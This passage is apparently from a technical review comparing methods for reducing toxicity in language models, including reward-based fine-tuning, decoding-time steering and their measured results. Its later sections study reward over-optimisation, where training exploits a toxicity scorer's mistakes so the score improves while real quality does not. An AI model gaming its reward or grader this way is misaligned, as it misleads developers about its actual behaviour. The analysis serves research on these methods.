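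A target of 18 nats is very loose. If it applies to a whole completion of 20 tokens, a typical completion could become e¹⁸, or about 66 million, times as probable as it was under GPT-2. In the table above, removing toxic text entirely took 0.36 nats, and even for a prompt with 90% toxic completions it would take only 2.3. The penalty therefore allows many changes unrelated to toxicity. Of the five completions that Faal and colleagues print from the finished model, one drifts to a team's budget and another to growing a company. Five examples are weak evidence, but such drift would be consistent with a loose penalty.

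The toxicity results are striking. They cover 2,000 toxic and 2,000 harmless prompts, with 20 completions each.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, harmless prompts | Toxicity probability, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 0.642 | 0.700 | 0.357 | 0.234 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.487 | 0.454 | 0.287 | 0.139 |
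| PPLM | 0.606 | 0.657 | 0.426 | 0.337 |
| DExperts | 0.684 | 0.668 | 0.343 | 0.216 |
| Reinforce-Detoxify | 0.174 | 0.040 | 0.118 | 0.005 |

PPLM and DExperts steer GPT-2's generation without changing the model. With Reinforce-Detoxify, only about 80 of the 2,000 toxic prompts and 10 of the harmless ones still led to a toxic completion. If every toxic prompt were equally likely to produce a toxic completion, the share of toxic completions would have fallen from about 5.8% to 0.2%.

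That drop is large but far short of the theoretical optimum. With rewards of −1 and +1 and β at its starting value of 0.1, a 30% toxic share would fall to about one in a billion under the formula. The trained model falls short partly because training ends early and partly, no doubt, because the reward model and Perspective API sometimes classify the same text differently.

### Results for identity groups

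Faal and colleagues used BOLD to test how the method handles prompts about different groups. BOLD's prompts include Wikipedia sentences about men and women, four American ethnic groups and several religions.

| Subject of the prompts | Toxicity probability, GPT-2 | Toxicity probability, Reinforce-Detoxify | Perplexity, GPT-2 | Perplexity, Reinforce-Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 52% | 2.2% | 71 | 78 |
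| Men | 43% | 2.0% | 73 | 76 |
| European Americans | 37% | 1.8% | 84 | 83 |
| African Americans | 45% | 1.8% | 83 | 78 |
| Asian Americans | 37% | 3.4% | 81 | 79 |
| Latino Americans | 43% | 2.0% | 81 | 74 |
| Religion | 45% | 2.0% | 71 | 95 |

Toxicity fell sharply for every group, and the gap between the highest and lowest rates shrank from 15 percentage points to less than two. But not all relative differences shrank. Prompts about European and Asian Americans had the same toxicity rate before training, but afterwards the rate for Asian Americans was nearly twice that for European Americans.

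All the rates in the last toxicity column are also several times the same model's 0.5% rate on harmless prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Faal and colleagues attribute this to bias in the language model. Bias in Perspective API or a difference between the two sets of prompts could equally explain it, and their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

For religion, perplexity rose from 71 to 95, which suggests that the text became noticeably less natural. The paper gives only one figure for all religions combined, based on 639 prompts, so a single religion might account for most of the rise. Perplexity fell slightly for the four ethnic groups, but that is not necessarily an improvement, since stock phrases are also easy to predict. Faal and colleagues write that the text was about as diverse as GPT-2's, but they report no diversity scores.

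Completions from a version trained without the KL penalty soon break down into fragments such as "cour cour cour" or repeat "with the relationship" until the text ends. These outputs are non-toxic but useless. They confirm Korbak and colleagues' argument and show that even a loose penalty helps keep the text coherent.

### What the six tasks contribute

Faal and colleagues credit their reward model for much of the success, but they never trained a second GPT-2 against a simpler reward model to check. They instead compared two classifiers, one trained on all six tasks and one trained only to detect toxicity. The six-task classifier found 90% of the toxic comments, compared with 71% for the toxicity-only one, and 89% of the comments it flagged were toxic, compared with 83%. This shows that the extra tasks improve the classifier, but not that they improve the text GPT-2 writes after being trained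 against it. The comparison also doesn't establish that the classifier is less biased, since the scores are for all comments and not specifically for harmless ones that mention a minority.

The comparison with other detoxification methods doesn't settle the matter either, because none of the others uses reinforcement learning. Some evidence suggests that an ordinary reward would have done nearly as well. In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) trained a larger GPT-2 using PPO, with Perspective API's score as the reward. On harmless prompts, the model's toxicity probability fell from 0.52 to 0.044. The two studies differ too much for a precise comparison, but a reduction of more than 90% evidently does not require identity recognition.

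Lu and colleagues' figures also cast doubt on how well Faal and colleagues set up the rival methods. Lu and colleagues report that DExperts lowered toxicity probability from 0.52 to 0.13, whereas Faal and colleagues report a drop only from 0.23 to 0.22. The smaller model may explain part of this difference, but the advantage of Reinforce-Detoxify over steering is probably smaller than its paper suggests.

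### Whether the reward and the grade are independent

Faal and colleagues trained the reward model on Civil Comments and scored the fine-tuned model's outputs with Perspective API. If Perspective API was trained on the same comments, it could share the reward model's mistakes, and the fine-tuned model would get better toxicity scores by exploiting them.

The public evidence is mixed on whether Perspective API was trained on Civil Comments. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports that data sets like Civil Comments underpin the API. In Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, the company says it publicly shared training data for the service, but does not name the data. Lees and colleagues at Jigsaw and Google, however, describe a proprietary training set of 38 million records, taken from texts that clients had sent to the API. They used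 Civil Comments to test how well their new model performed without further training, which would make little sense if it had already been trained on those comments. But when that model launched in December 2021, it served ten newly added languages, while English scores still came from an older model.

Shared training data is therefore plausible but unproven, though the Civil Comments raters followed Jigsaw's guidelines for Perspective API. Severe toxicity, insult, threat, identity attack and sexually explicit text are labels in the reward model's second task and are also among the attributes listed in Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*. Human ratings of the finished model's text would have been a real check, but Faal and colleagues did not collect any.

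### Rewarding each sentence

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) query Perspective API after every sentence, because a single reward for the whole text does not identify which part was toxic. The reward for a sentence is the toxicity score of the text before it minus the score of the text up to and including it.

Suppose a text's toxicity score is 0.05 after its first sentence, 0.60 after the second and 0.50 after the third. The rewards are then −0.05, −0.55 and +0.10, so the second sentence receives nearly all the penalty. The rewards sum to −0.50, the negative of the full text's toxicity. The usual whole-text reward, one minus the toxicity, would be 0.50. The two totals always differ by exactly 1, so if training counts early and late rewards equally, both rewards have the same optimum, and the only advantage of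 the sentence-level reward is that the model learns faster.

The sentence reward worked considerably better than the whole-text reward. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-2 Large with completions of up to 48 tokens, taking the highest toxicity among four completions for each prompt and averaging it over the prompts. The average was 0.192 for the original model, 0.130 with the whole-text reward and 0.081 with the sentence reward. Perplexity rose from 9.6 to 11.8 with the whole-text reward but only to 9.8 with the sentence reward. Longer training might let the whole-text version catch up. The sentence reward also requires more queries to the scorer, and Wu and colleagues used the same scorer to grade the results.

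### Sorting completions instead of weighing them

Lu and colleagues' own method, Quark, does without advantages, clipping and a value function. It repeats three steps:

1. Sample completions and add them, with their scores, to a growing pool.
2. Sort the pool by score and divide it into five equal groups, each with its own marker token.
3. Train the model by ordinary next-token prediction on all five groups, with the group's marker in front of each text.

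To get clean text, the developer puts the best group's marker in front of the prompt. The model also generates new samples from that marker, so the best group keeps improving. Only the order of the scores matters, so the method is robust to badly scaled scores. Because the model trains on the worst group too, it can still write toxic text, but it learns to do so after a different marker.

Quark also has a KL penalty, but in the opposite direction, KL(π₀ ‖ π). It penalises the model for dropping tokens that the original model would have written, whereas the PPO penalty is for writing tokens that the original would not have written. The formula for the optimum therefore does not apply to Quark.

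On 10,000 harmless prompts with 25 completions each, Quark reduced the large GPT-2's toxicity probability from 0.52 to 0.035, and PPO reduced it to 0.044. Perplexity rose from 11.3 to 12.5 with Quark and to 14.3 with PPO. The improvement in toxicity carried over to creative writing prompts, which neither method had trained on. On these, toxicity probability fell from 0.61 to 0.018 with Quark and to 0.048 with PPO.

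Perspective API supplied both the reward and these grades, so the human ratings are especially important. Raters comparing Quark's texts with the original GPT-2's found Quark's less toxic in 21% of cases and GPT-2's in 7%. On the main set of prompts, Quark tied with PPO, with each rated less toxic in 12% of cases, although Lu and colleagues write that raters found Quark less toxic than every alternative. Quark also tied with a model that had only been trained further on non-toxic text, even though Perspective API gave that model a toxicity probability ten times Quark's.

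The scorer could still be right despite the tie. A toxicity probability of 0.36 over 25 completions can mean that fewer than 2% of single completions are toxic, so raters comparing two texts will seldom see the difference. But the tie does mean that the large gaps in the automatic scores correspond to small gaps in what a typical reader would notice.

### Learning from good replies

Developers can also train a model on example replies instead of using a reward. Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2023), in *Let the Models Respond*, compared the two approaches on two chat models, RedPajama 3B and Falcon 7B. They trained one copy of each model on counter-narratives, which are replies that argue against a hateful statement, and another by reinforcement learning, with a hate-speech classifier as the reward. They used Perspective API to grade the replies to 5,549 toxic prompts.

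Counter-narratives reduced RedPajama's share of toxic replies from 13% to 9%, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 10%. For Falcon, both methods reduced the share from 10% to 8%. On a second set of prompts, counter-narratives did slightly better than reinforcement learning for both models.

Reinforcement learning removed only about a fifth to a quarter of the toxic replies, far less than in the GPT-2 studies. The models Scalena and colleagues used had already learned to follow instructions and produced fewer toxic replies to begin with, and only a small set of added parameters was trained. The reward came from a classifier trained on a hate-speech dataset built separately from Perspective API. This last difference could mean that some of the larger reductions elsewhere depend on a reward that closely resembles the score used for evaluation, but the studies differ in too many ways to be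 sure.

In the published examples, the two methods also led to different kinds of replies. Training on counter-narratives produced objections to the insult, while reinforcement learning tended to produce a change of subject or a kind remark. The reward penalises hate but does not require an answer to it, so it does not encourage replies that argue back.

Scalena and colleagues measured how strongly each word of the prompt influenced the reply. Training on counter-narratives spread this influence more evenly over the prompt, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged. They call these experiments preliminary.

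### Toxicity in general preference training

Companies that build chat models usually want much more than an absence of insults. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI researchers describe InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that they trained on general human preferences. About 40 contractors wrote model answers and ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A reward model learned to give the preferred response y_w a higher score than the rejected one y_l, by minimising

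−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A difference of 2 between the scores, as in the earlier example, means a predicted 88% chance that a contractor prefers the clean response. The researchers then trained GPT-3 with PPO and a KL penalty.

This reward does not include a toxicity score. Toxicity affects it only through the rankings, and during training the contractors put helpfulness to the user first. The researchers then measured toxicity on 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts with three instructions. The table gives the average Perspective API score for the 175-billion-parameter models.

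| Instruction | GPT-3 | GPT-3 trained only on model answers | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, InstructGPT was no less toxic than GPT-3. It was 16% less toxic when asked to be respectful and 40% more toxic when asked to be offensive. Human raters also found it less toxic with the respectful instruction and about as toxic without one. Training had made the model follow instructions more closely without making it less toxic by default. The reward encouraged this because complying with a request for offensive text is, in a narrow sense, helpful.

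Human raters judged the model trained only on the contractors' answers to be the least toxic of the three, but they also liked its completions least and thought its completions followed least well from the prompt. The researchers suspect that the model often wrote very short or broken text, which would be another case of a good toxicity score for a poor reason.

Later methods changed how developers optimise preferences but kept the same objective. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) rearranges the formula for the optimum to give the reward, r = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z. Z cancels when one completion's reward is subtracted from another's. In the example with β = 1, log(0.055/0.3) is −1.7 and log(0.945/0.7) is +0.3, so the difference is −2, which matches the difference between the two rewards. A developer can therefore train the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, without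 a separate reward model. To reduce toxicity, the pairs need to include clean texts preferred over toxic ones.

*Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) lists toxicity probabilities of 0.026 for the large GPT-2 after DPO and 0.035 for Quark, but the two may not be directly comparable. The Quark and PPO figures come from Lu and colleagues, whose unmodified GPT-2 scored 0.52, while the unmodified GPT-2 in the newer table scores 0.254. If the DPO figure should be compared with the 0.254 baseline, DPO reduced toxicity by 90% and Quark by 93%. DPO also had a much higher perplexity, 21.6.

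*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the same optimum applies whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check that an answer is correct. It therefore also applies when a developer adds a toxicity score to a general reward. With r = r_help + w r_clean, where w is the weight on cleanliness, the optimum becomes

π* ∝ π₀ · exp(r_help/β) · exp(w r_clean/β)

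If a toxic answer gains two points for doing what the user asked and loses two for its tone, the effects cancel, and its odds relative to a neutral alternative are the same as in the original model. A developer who wants the model to stay polite even when users ask for abuse has to give tone more weight than obedience in such cases, either by adjusting w or through the instructions to the people who rank the answers.

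*Text Detoxification* (2025) uses a combined reward for a narrower task, rewriting toxic text in clean language. One part of the reward measures how clean the new version is, and the other measures how much of the meaning it keeps. Without the second part, a model could earn a high reward by writing clean text unrelated to the original. In the training method, GRPO, the model writes several versions of each text. Each version's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for the group, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 become advantages of about 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. Using the average as the baseline makes a value function unnecessary, as does Faal and colleagues' greedy baseline.

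*Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) removes the external scorer. A language model can often recognise toxic text even when it also produces it, so the framework uses the model's own judgement to guide the detoxification. This avoids dependence on a service like Perspective API, which is about to close. But kinds of abuse that the model fails to recognise will probably survive the training, so an outside scorer or human raters would still have to check for them.

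## Steering generation with a reward model

Instead of fine-tuning a model on a reward, developers can leave its weights unchanged and apply the reward during generation, either by choosing among finished completions or by changing the probabilities of each next token. On GPT-2 Large, the best of these methods reduce toxicity about as much as fine-tuning does. However, they need extra computation for every text, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without using these methods.

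### Choosing among finished completions

The simplest method is best-of-n, which draws n completions, scores them all and returns the one with the best score. Xu and colleagues' filter works this way, with n = 10.

Suppose 30% of a prompt's completions are toxic and the scorer never ranks a toxic completion above a clean one. Best-of-4 then returns toxic text only when all four completions are toxic, which has a probability of 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. If 90% of the completions are toxic, the probability is 66%, and reducing it to below 1% would take 44 completions.

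Mistakes by the scorer matter more than the number of draws. Suppose the scorer only labels texts clean or toxic, and labels one in ten toxic completions clean. In the 30% example, best-of-4 then returns toxic text 4.6% of the time, and further draws can't bring this below 4.1%. With a finer-grained score, further draws also give the program more chances to pick a text that the scorer overrates.

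Generating four completions takes four times the computation of generating one. The program can generate them in parallel, but the user sees nothing until all four are complete. If a completion only has to reach a threshold score, the program can instead generate up to four, one at a time, and stop at the first that passes. With a perfect scorer, this takes 1.4 completions on average in the 30% example and gives the same 0.8% chance of a toxic output.

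Best-of-n also stays close to the original model. Its KL divergence from that model is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, a bound that Mudgal, Lee and colleagues use in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023). For n = 4, the bound is 0.64 nats. If the scorer only labels completions as clean or toxic and the program breaks ties at random, the actual divergence in the example is 0.32 nats, and the clean completions keep their relative probabilities.

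### Changing the odds of the next token

Token-level steering intervenes earlier. At each step, the program takes the k most probable next tokens, gets a reward r(v) for the text with each candidate v added, and samples from

p_new(v) ∝ p(v) e^(γ r(v))

where γ is the steering strength. This is the same as adding γ r(v) to the token's log-probability and renormalising. The formula resembles the optimum for fine-tuning with a KL penalty, with γ in place of 1/β, but it applies to one token at a time.

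Suppose the text so far is "Your idea is" and there are three candidates.

| Next token | Original probability | Reward | γ = 1 | γ = 5 | γ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stupid | 50% | 0.1 | 31.8% | 2.1% | almost 0 |
| interesting | 30% | 0.9 | 42.5% | 69.7% | 99.6% |
| new | 20% | 0.8 | 25.6% | 28.2% | 0.4% |

At γ = 5, the insult is rare and both harmless words remain likely. At γ = 50, a reward difference of 0.1 between two harmless words determines which one the model generates, although that difference has almost nothing to do with toxicity. Very strong steering therefore makes text less varied and often less natural.

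### Scoring a text that isn't finished

The reward in this formula scores an unfinished text, but most reward models are trained only on finished ones. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a reward model trained only to compare whole texts may give unfinished texts any score. For example, it could fit its training data perfectly by scoring every finished text correctly, yet give every unfinished text a 0. Steering with this model would affect only the last token.

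Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, deal with this by training on every beginning of every text. Their method, RAD, uses a small GPT-2 as the reward model and about 2 million human-rated comments from Jigsaw. If a comment has l tokens and label y, and r_t is the prediction after t tokens, the loss is

Σ_t t (r_t − y)² / (l(l + 1)/2)

The factor t gives more weight to later predictions, which are based on more of the comment. For a three-token comment with label 1 and predictions of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, the loss is (1 × 0.36 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.01)/6, or about 0.12. When many comments share a beginning, the best prediction for that beginning is roughly the average of their labels.

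That average reflects how people finish such comments, but the language model may finish them differently. Controlled decoding, a method by Mudgal and colleagues, instead learns a value function, which gives the average reward of the finished text if the original model continues from this point. If the model would follow "You are" with something kind 80% of the time (reward 1) and with an insult 20% of the time (reward 0), the value of "You are" is 0.8.

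Mudgal and colleagues train the value function in two ways. In the first, the original model finishes many texts, and the reward for each finished text becomes the target for every unfinished version of that text. The second sets the target for an unfinished text to the average value of its possible next steps, weighted by the model's probabilities. It can learn from existing texts, so it needs no new completions.

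Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, object that such averages can steer generation away from the best response. In their example, one beginning leads equally often to a response with reward 6 and one with reward −6, so its value is 0. Another always leads to a response with reward 4, so controlled decoding prefers it, although only the first can lead to the response with reward 6. They propose scoring each beginning by the best response it can lead to.

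That proposal seems a poor fit for toxicity. Almost any beginning has some polite ending, so nearly all beginnings would get the top score until the abusive word itself appeared. The formula for the fine-tuning optimum implies a score between the average and the best case, β log E[e^(r/β)], where E is the average over the original model's endings. With β = 1, this score is 5.3 for the first beginning and 4 for the second. The average is therefore too pessimistic in this example, because it is calculated as if the model will finish the text without further steering.

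### Steering by token or by block

Mudgal and colleagues also use the value function to choose between blocks of text. The program samples several continuations of, say, 32 tokens, keeps the one with the highest value and repeats from there. The user can start reading after the first block is chosen. When the reward was the length of the reply, choosing among six blocks at a time worked about as well as choosing among 50 complete replies.

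The results were weaker for helpfulness and harmlessness, which are closer to toxicity. Token-level steering hardly improved on the fine-tuning baselines. Block-level steering improved the replies substantially but did not match best-of-n. The value function is probably the weak point. When Mudgal and colleagues used it to predict which of two finished replies people preferred, it was right 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model it had learned from and 50% for guessing.

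RAD did much better on toxicity itself. Deng and Raffel drew 25 completions per prompt from GPT-2 Large and graded them with Perspective API.

| Setting (k = 20) | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.384 | 25.7% | 11.3 |
| RAD, γ = 10 | 0.265 | 7.6% | 12.5 |
| RAD, γ = 50 | 0.183 | 1.4% | 13.1 |
| RAD, γ = 100 | 0.148 | 0.5% | 13.7 |
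| RAD, γ = 300 | 0.099 | 0.1% | 20.0 |

Raising γ to 100 removed most of the toxicity and increased perplexity only slightly. Tripling γ from there removed little more toxicity and made the text much less fluent. Raising the number of candidates, k, from 20 to 50 at γ = 10 barely changed toxicity but increased perplexity to 16.9, because the program could choose less likely words.

The reward model has to score 20 candidates for every token generated. RAD's reward model processes text only from left to right, so it can reuse stored computation and handle just the new token each time. Deng and Raffel estimate that RAD still multiplies the computation for GPT-2 Large by 3.4, but for the much larger LLaMA 65B by only 1.03. Rashid and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that scores every possible next token in one pass. On a summarisation task, this cut the average generation time from 19.4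 to 2.99 seconds.

### Earlier methods: PPLM, GeDi and DExperts

Methods for steering a fixed model existed before RAD. At each step, PPLM (2019) uses gradients from a small classifier to adjust the language model's activations so that the next token is more suitable, then computes the prediction again.

GeDi and DExperts replace the classifier with additional language models. GeDi compares how likely a token is in toxic and in non-toxic text, then uses Bayes' rule to estimate whether the text is toxic. DExperts uses an expert model trained on clean text and an anti-expert model trained on toxic text. It multiplies each token's probability by the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, raised to a chosen power. With a power of 1, if the expert gives an insult a probability of 0.02 and the anti-expert gives it 0.20, the insult's weight falls by a factor of ten.

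In 2023, Deng and Raffel rescored the outputs of the older methods alongside their own. The toxicity probability was 24.0% for PPLM, 5.5% for GeDi and 2.1% for DExperts. DExperts was therefore strong for its time, while PPLM barely improved on the original model.

### Estimating where a text is heading

A newer approach returns to the question of how an unfinished text will end. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a next token, given that the whole text will be clean, is

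p(v | clean) ∝ p(v) × P(clean | the text so far, v)

The second factor is an average over all possible continuations, which are far too many to list. In *TRACE Back from the Future*, Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025) compute it exactly for a hidden Markov model, a simpler model that imitates the original. A hidden Markov model generates text by moving between hidden states, each with fixed probabilities for the token it produces and the state that comes next.

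Their classifier is equally simple. It gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights, so a text with weights of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.2 gets a score of 0.19. Since both parts work token by token, the program can start at the end of the text and work backwards:

E_t(z) = Σ_z′ p(z′ | z) × w(z′) × E_(t+1)(z′)

Here E_t(z) is the expected product of the remaining weights when the model is in state z after t tokens, and w(z′) is the average weight of the tokens that state z′ emits. At the end of the text, E is 1.

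Suppose there are only two states, calm and hostile, with average weights of 0.99 and 0.80. A calm state follows a calm one 90% of the time, and a hostile state follows a hostile one 70% of the time. With one token left, E is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.97 from the calm state and 0.86 from the hostile one. With two tokens left, E is 0.93 from the calm state and 0.77 from the hostile one. A harmless word that usually leads to hostile text therefore loses probability before any abuse appears. The program computes these values once and reuses them for every prompt.

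Multiplying token weights ignores context, as ARCA's token-by-token toxicity scores do. Weng and colleagues confirm that neural classifiers predict toxicity scores more accurately. Steering with the token weights still worked well, which suggests that a good forecast can make up for a crude classifier.

The hidden Markov model also retains too little information about the earlier text. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* gives the example "they fired the coach after just one". A reader expects "season" or "game" next, but the hidden Markov model makes almost the same prediction if "employee" replaces "coach". The paper's method, LTLA (Learning to Look Ahead), estimates the current hidden state from the language model's internal values and uses the hidden Markov model for the rest of the forecast. This cut the perplexity of its next-token forecasts by 60%.

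### How far the published figures are comparable

The paper compares LTLA with earlier methods on GPT-2 Large. The table below gives its main figures, each with the original model's score from the study that produced it. TRACE is Weng and colleagues' method.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Original model: expected maximum toxicity | Original model: perplexity |
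|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.3 | 0.527 | 11.3 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.5 | 0.527 | 11.3 |
| DPO | 0.180 | 2.6% | 21.6 | 0.385 | 25.6 |
| TRACE | 0.163 | 1.6% | 29.8 | 0.385 | 25.6 |
| LTLA | 0.152 | 1.5% | 29.8 | 0.385 | 25.6 |

Measured against their own baselines, PPO lowered expected maximum toxicity by 59% and LTLA by 61%. LTLA seems clearly better than PPO in its own table because the table lists just one original model, with an expected maximum toxicity of 0.385, even though Lu and colleagues scored PPO and Quark in 2022 with an older version of Perspective API.

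The older steering methods show how much the scorer changed. LTLA's table lists DExperts at 0.314 and PPLM at 0.520, which would make PPLM far more toxic than the original model. When Deng and Raffel rescored them, DExperts got 0.201 and PPLM got 0.376. Nobody rescored the PPO outputs, but if their score fell in the same proportion as that of DExperts or the original model, it would be about 0.14 to 0.16, about the same as LTLA's. This is a rough guess, since PPO was trained against the older scorer and might lose some of its advantage under the new one.

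The perplexities have the same problem. Weng and colleagues take the perplexities of PPO and Quark as a sign of repetitive text because they are far below 25.6. But both methods raised perplexity above that of the model each started from. Weng and colleagues have better reason to suspect DPO, which they trained themselves, because its perplexity was below that of their own baseline and its texts contained fewer distinct word pairs.

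LTLA's table doesn't include RAD, but the two studies' baselines are almost identical in toxicity (0.384 and 0.385). At γ = 100, RAD reduced toxicity to 0.148 and raised perplexity by 21%, while LTLA reduced toxicity to 0.152 and raised perplexity by 17%. On this evidence, LTLA isn't clearly better at reducing toxicity than RAD, which dates from 2023. LTLA's advantage is speed on small models, since it adds only 14% to generation time. RAD's result is somewhat more independent of the grader, because its reward model was trained on human ratings, whereas LTLA's classifier was trained on scores from the Perspective API, which also graded the output.

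LTLA's improvement over TRACE is tiny, considering how much better its forecasts are. It did hold up in longer texts, reducing toxicity probability from 22.6% to 0.6% for completions of 1,000 tokens with no rise in perplexity. (The paper's summary calls this measure "average toxicity", but its full results table labels it as a probability.)

Weng and colleagues' test on Gemma 2B, a newer model, is the fairest comparison with fine-tuning because they ran both DPO and TRACE themselves. Toxicity probability was 23% for the original model, 6% after DPO and 2% with TRACE. An OpenAI model rated the two methods' texts almost equally toxic and the DPO texts more fluent.

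### Using the model's own layers or its input

Self-constrained decoding needs no separate reward model. In *DSCD*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compute next-token predictions from several of the model's layers, not just the last. They find the layer where safe and unsafe text differ most and combine its prediction with those of two other layers to estimate how likely each token would be in a toxic continuation. They then divide the final layer's probabilities by this estimate.

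For example, suppose the final layer gives a rude word a probability of 0.4 and a polite one 0.3, and the toxic estimate gives them 0.5 and 0.1. The ratios are 0.8 and 3, so the polite word has a probability of 79% after renormalising. Only words with a fairly high probability in the final layer are considered, because otherwise a nonsense word with a tiny toxic estimate could have the highest ratio.

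Dong and colleagues measured how often models answered adversarial requests safely, so their results are not comparable with the toxicity scores above. Steering raised the average rate of safe answers from 36% to 51% for an uncensored Llama 2 model and from 42% to 58% for Qwen2 7B. Fine-tuning on example answers did better than steering on the Llama model (72%) and slightly worse on Qwen2 (56%). Using both methods gave 76% for the Llama model and 74% for Qwen2, so steering can be used with fine-tuning as well as instead of it.

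Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, change neither the weights nor the token probabilities. Their method, TIDE, changes the embeddings of the prompt's tokens. It adds small random changes, lets the model write a completion for each version and measures how the toxicity score responds. If X is the current set of embeddings, Φ(X) the toxicity of the resulting completion, U_i a random direction and μ a small step size, the estimated gradient is

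g = (1/N) Σ_i [(Φ(X + μU_i) − Φ(X)) / μ] U_i

Suppose the embeddings were a single number with a score Φ of 0.8, and that adding 0.1 to the number changes the score to 0.6, while subtracting 0.1 changes it to 0.9. The two estimates of the slope are −2 and −1, which average −1.5, so TIDE increases the number to lower the score. It repeats this until the score falls below 0.5. The changes to the embeddings are so small that the nearest tokens are still those of the original prompt.

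On 1,199 especially difficult prompts, TIDE reduced GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability from 63.9% to 0.3%. RAD reduced it to 12.0% at about the same perplexity. These figures also come from a different setting than LTLA's, with three completions per prompt instead of 25 and a temperature of 0.1. DExperts, which did well in Deng and Raffel's comparison, only reduced toxicity probability to 56.2% here. The low temperature may be part of the reason, since one token often has nearly all the probability and a moderate adjustment doesn't change which token is chosen.

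TIDE keeps trying until Perspective API gives a passing score, and the same API grades the result, which makes its 0.3% less surprising. When Saglam and Kalogerias checked the texts with a second scorer, TIDE still did better than the baselines at similar perplexity. However, the baselines do not include best-of-n, which could use the same scorer and the same number of completions, so it is unclear how much the gradient estimate contributes. TIDE takes up to nine seconds per prompt, compared with about one second for RAD.

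### Steering compared with fine-tuning

| | Fine-tuning | Best-of-n | Token-level steering | TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computation per text | None | n − 1 more completions, plus scoring | 14% for LTLA; 3% to 240% for RAD | Dozens of trial completions |
| Changing the strength | Train again | Change n | Change γ | Change the pass mark |
| Access to the model | Weights | Completions | Next-token probabilities; for LTLA also internal values | Input embeddings and completions |
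| Removing it | Restore the old weights or train again | Switch it off | Switch it off | Switch it off |

Fine-tuning takes a lot of computation at the start but adds none during generation, so it suits a model that will write a lot of text under a fixed policy. Steering takes less computation to set up and to change. Once the hidden Markov model is ready, Weng and colleagues can train a classifier for a new attribute in about ten seconds. Mudgal and colleagues combined a reward for helpful, harmless replies with a penalty on length and could change the balance without retraining. Their value function also worked well when they moved it to a different language model.

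With γ = 100, RAD reduced the toxicity probability of LLaMA 7B from 21% to 7%, a much smaller drop than on GPT-2 Large. Deng and Raffel suspect that the reward model gave distorted scores because it splits text into tokens differently from LLaMA. Raising γ to 500 reduced the probability to 1.6% but more than doubled perplexity.

Access to the model often determines which method someone can use. A customer who can only send prompts to a company's model can still use best-of-n, but the other methods need information that many companies withhold.

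Being able to switch steering off is useful to a company that runs its own model. The company could steer a public chatbot strongly and leave the same model unsteered for moderators who need to analyse abusive messages. If a model's weights are public, steering offers no protection against deliberate misuse, because users can leave out the steering code. Fine-tuning at least means that people download the detoxified version, although they can train it further.

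## What happens when the scorer is wrong

Every method described so far, whether it searches for toxic text or tries to prevent it, pushes a toxicity score as high or as low as possible. A text can get an extreme score because the score is accurate or because the scorer made a mistake, and optimisation selects for both. These mistakes are a nuisance in a search, but detoxification trains them into the model.

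Suppose 10 of a model's 10,000 completions are toxic, and the scorer flags all 10 along with 1% of the harmless ones. A search then returns about 110 completions, 100 of them harmless. Checking these wastes a reviewer's time, though a harmless completion such as "guinea pig" can be discarded at a glance. Jones and colleagues reduced such false alarms by avoiding whole-text classifiers, which ARCA's optimiser could fool.

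Fine-tuning against the same scorer makes all 110 completions rarer, including the harmless ones, and nobody reviews sentences that the model no longer writes. It also makes insults that the scorer misses more common. In the earlier example with β = 1, fine-tuning raised the probability of clean text from 70% to 94.5%, a relative increase of 35%. The probability of an insult that the scorer wrongly rated as clean would rise by the same proportion.

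### How quality falls while the score rises

Over-optimisation means continuing to raise a scorer's number after the quality it stands for has stopped improving. Measuring it takes a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its score the gold score. They then trained smaller reward models on 90,000 comparisons that the gold model had labelled, and optimised a version of GPT-3 against each one. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

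Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The gold score R followed one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β describes how quickly the scorer's errors cancel that gain. Both depend on the reward model and the method. This β is not the weight of the KL penalty.

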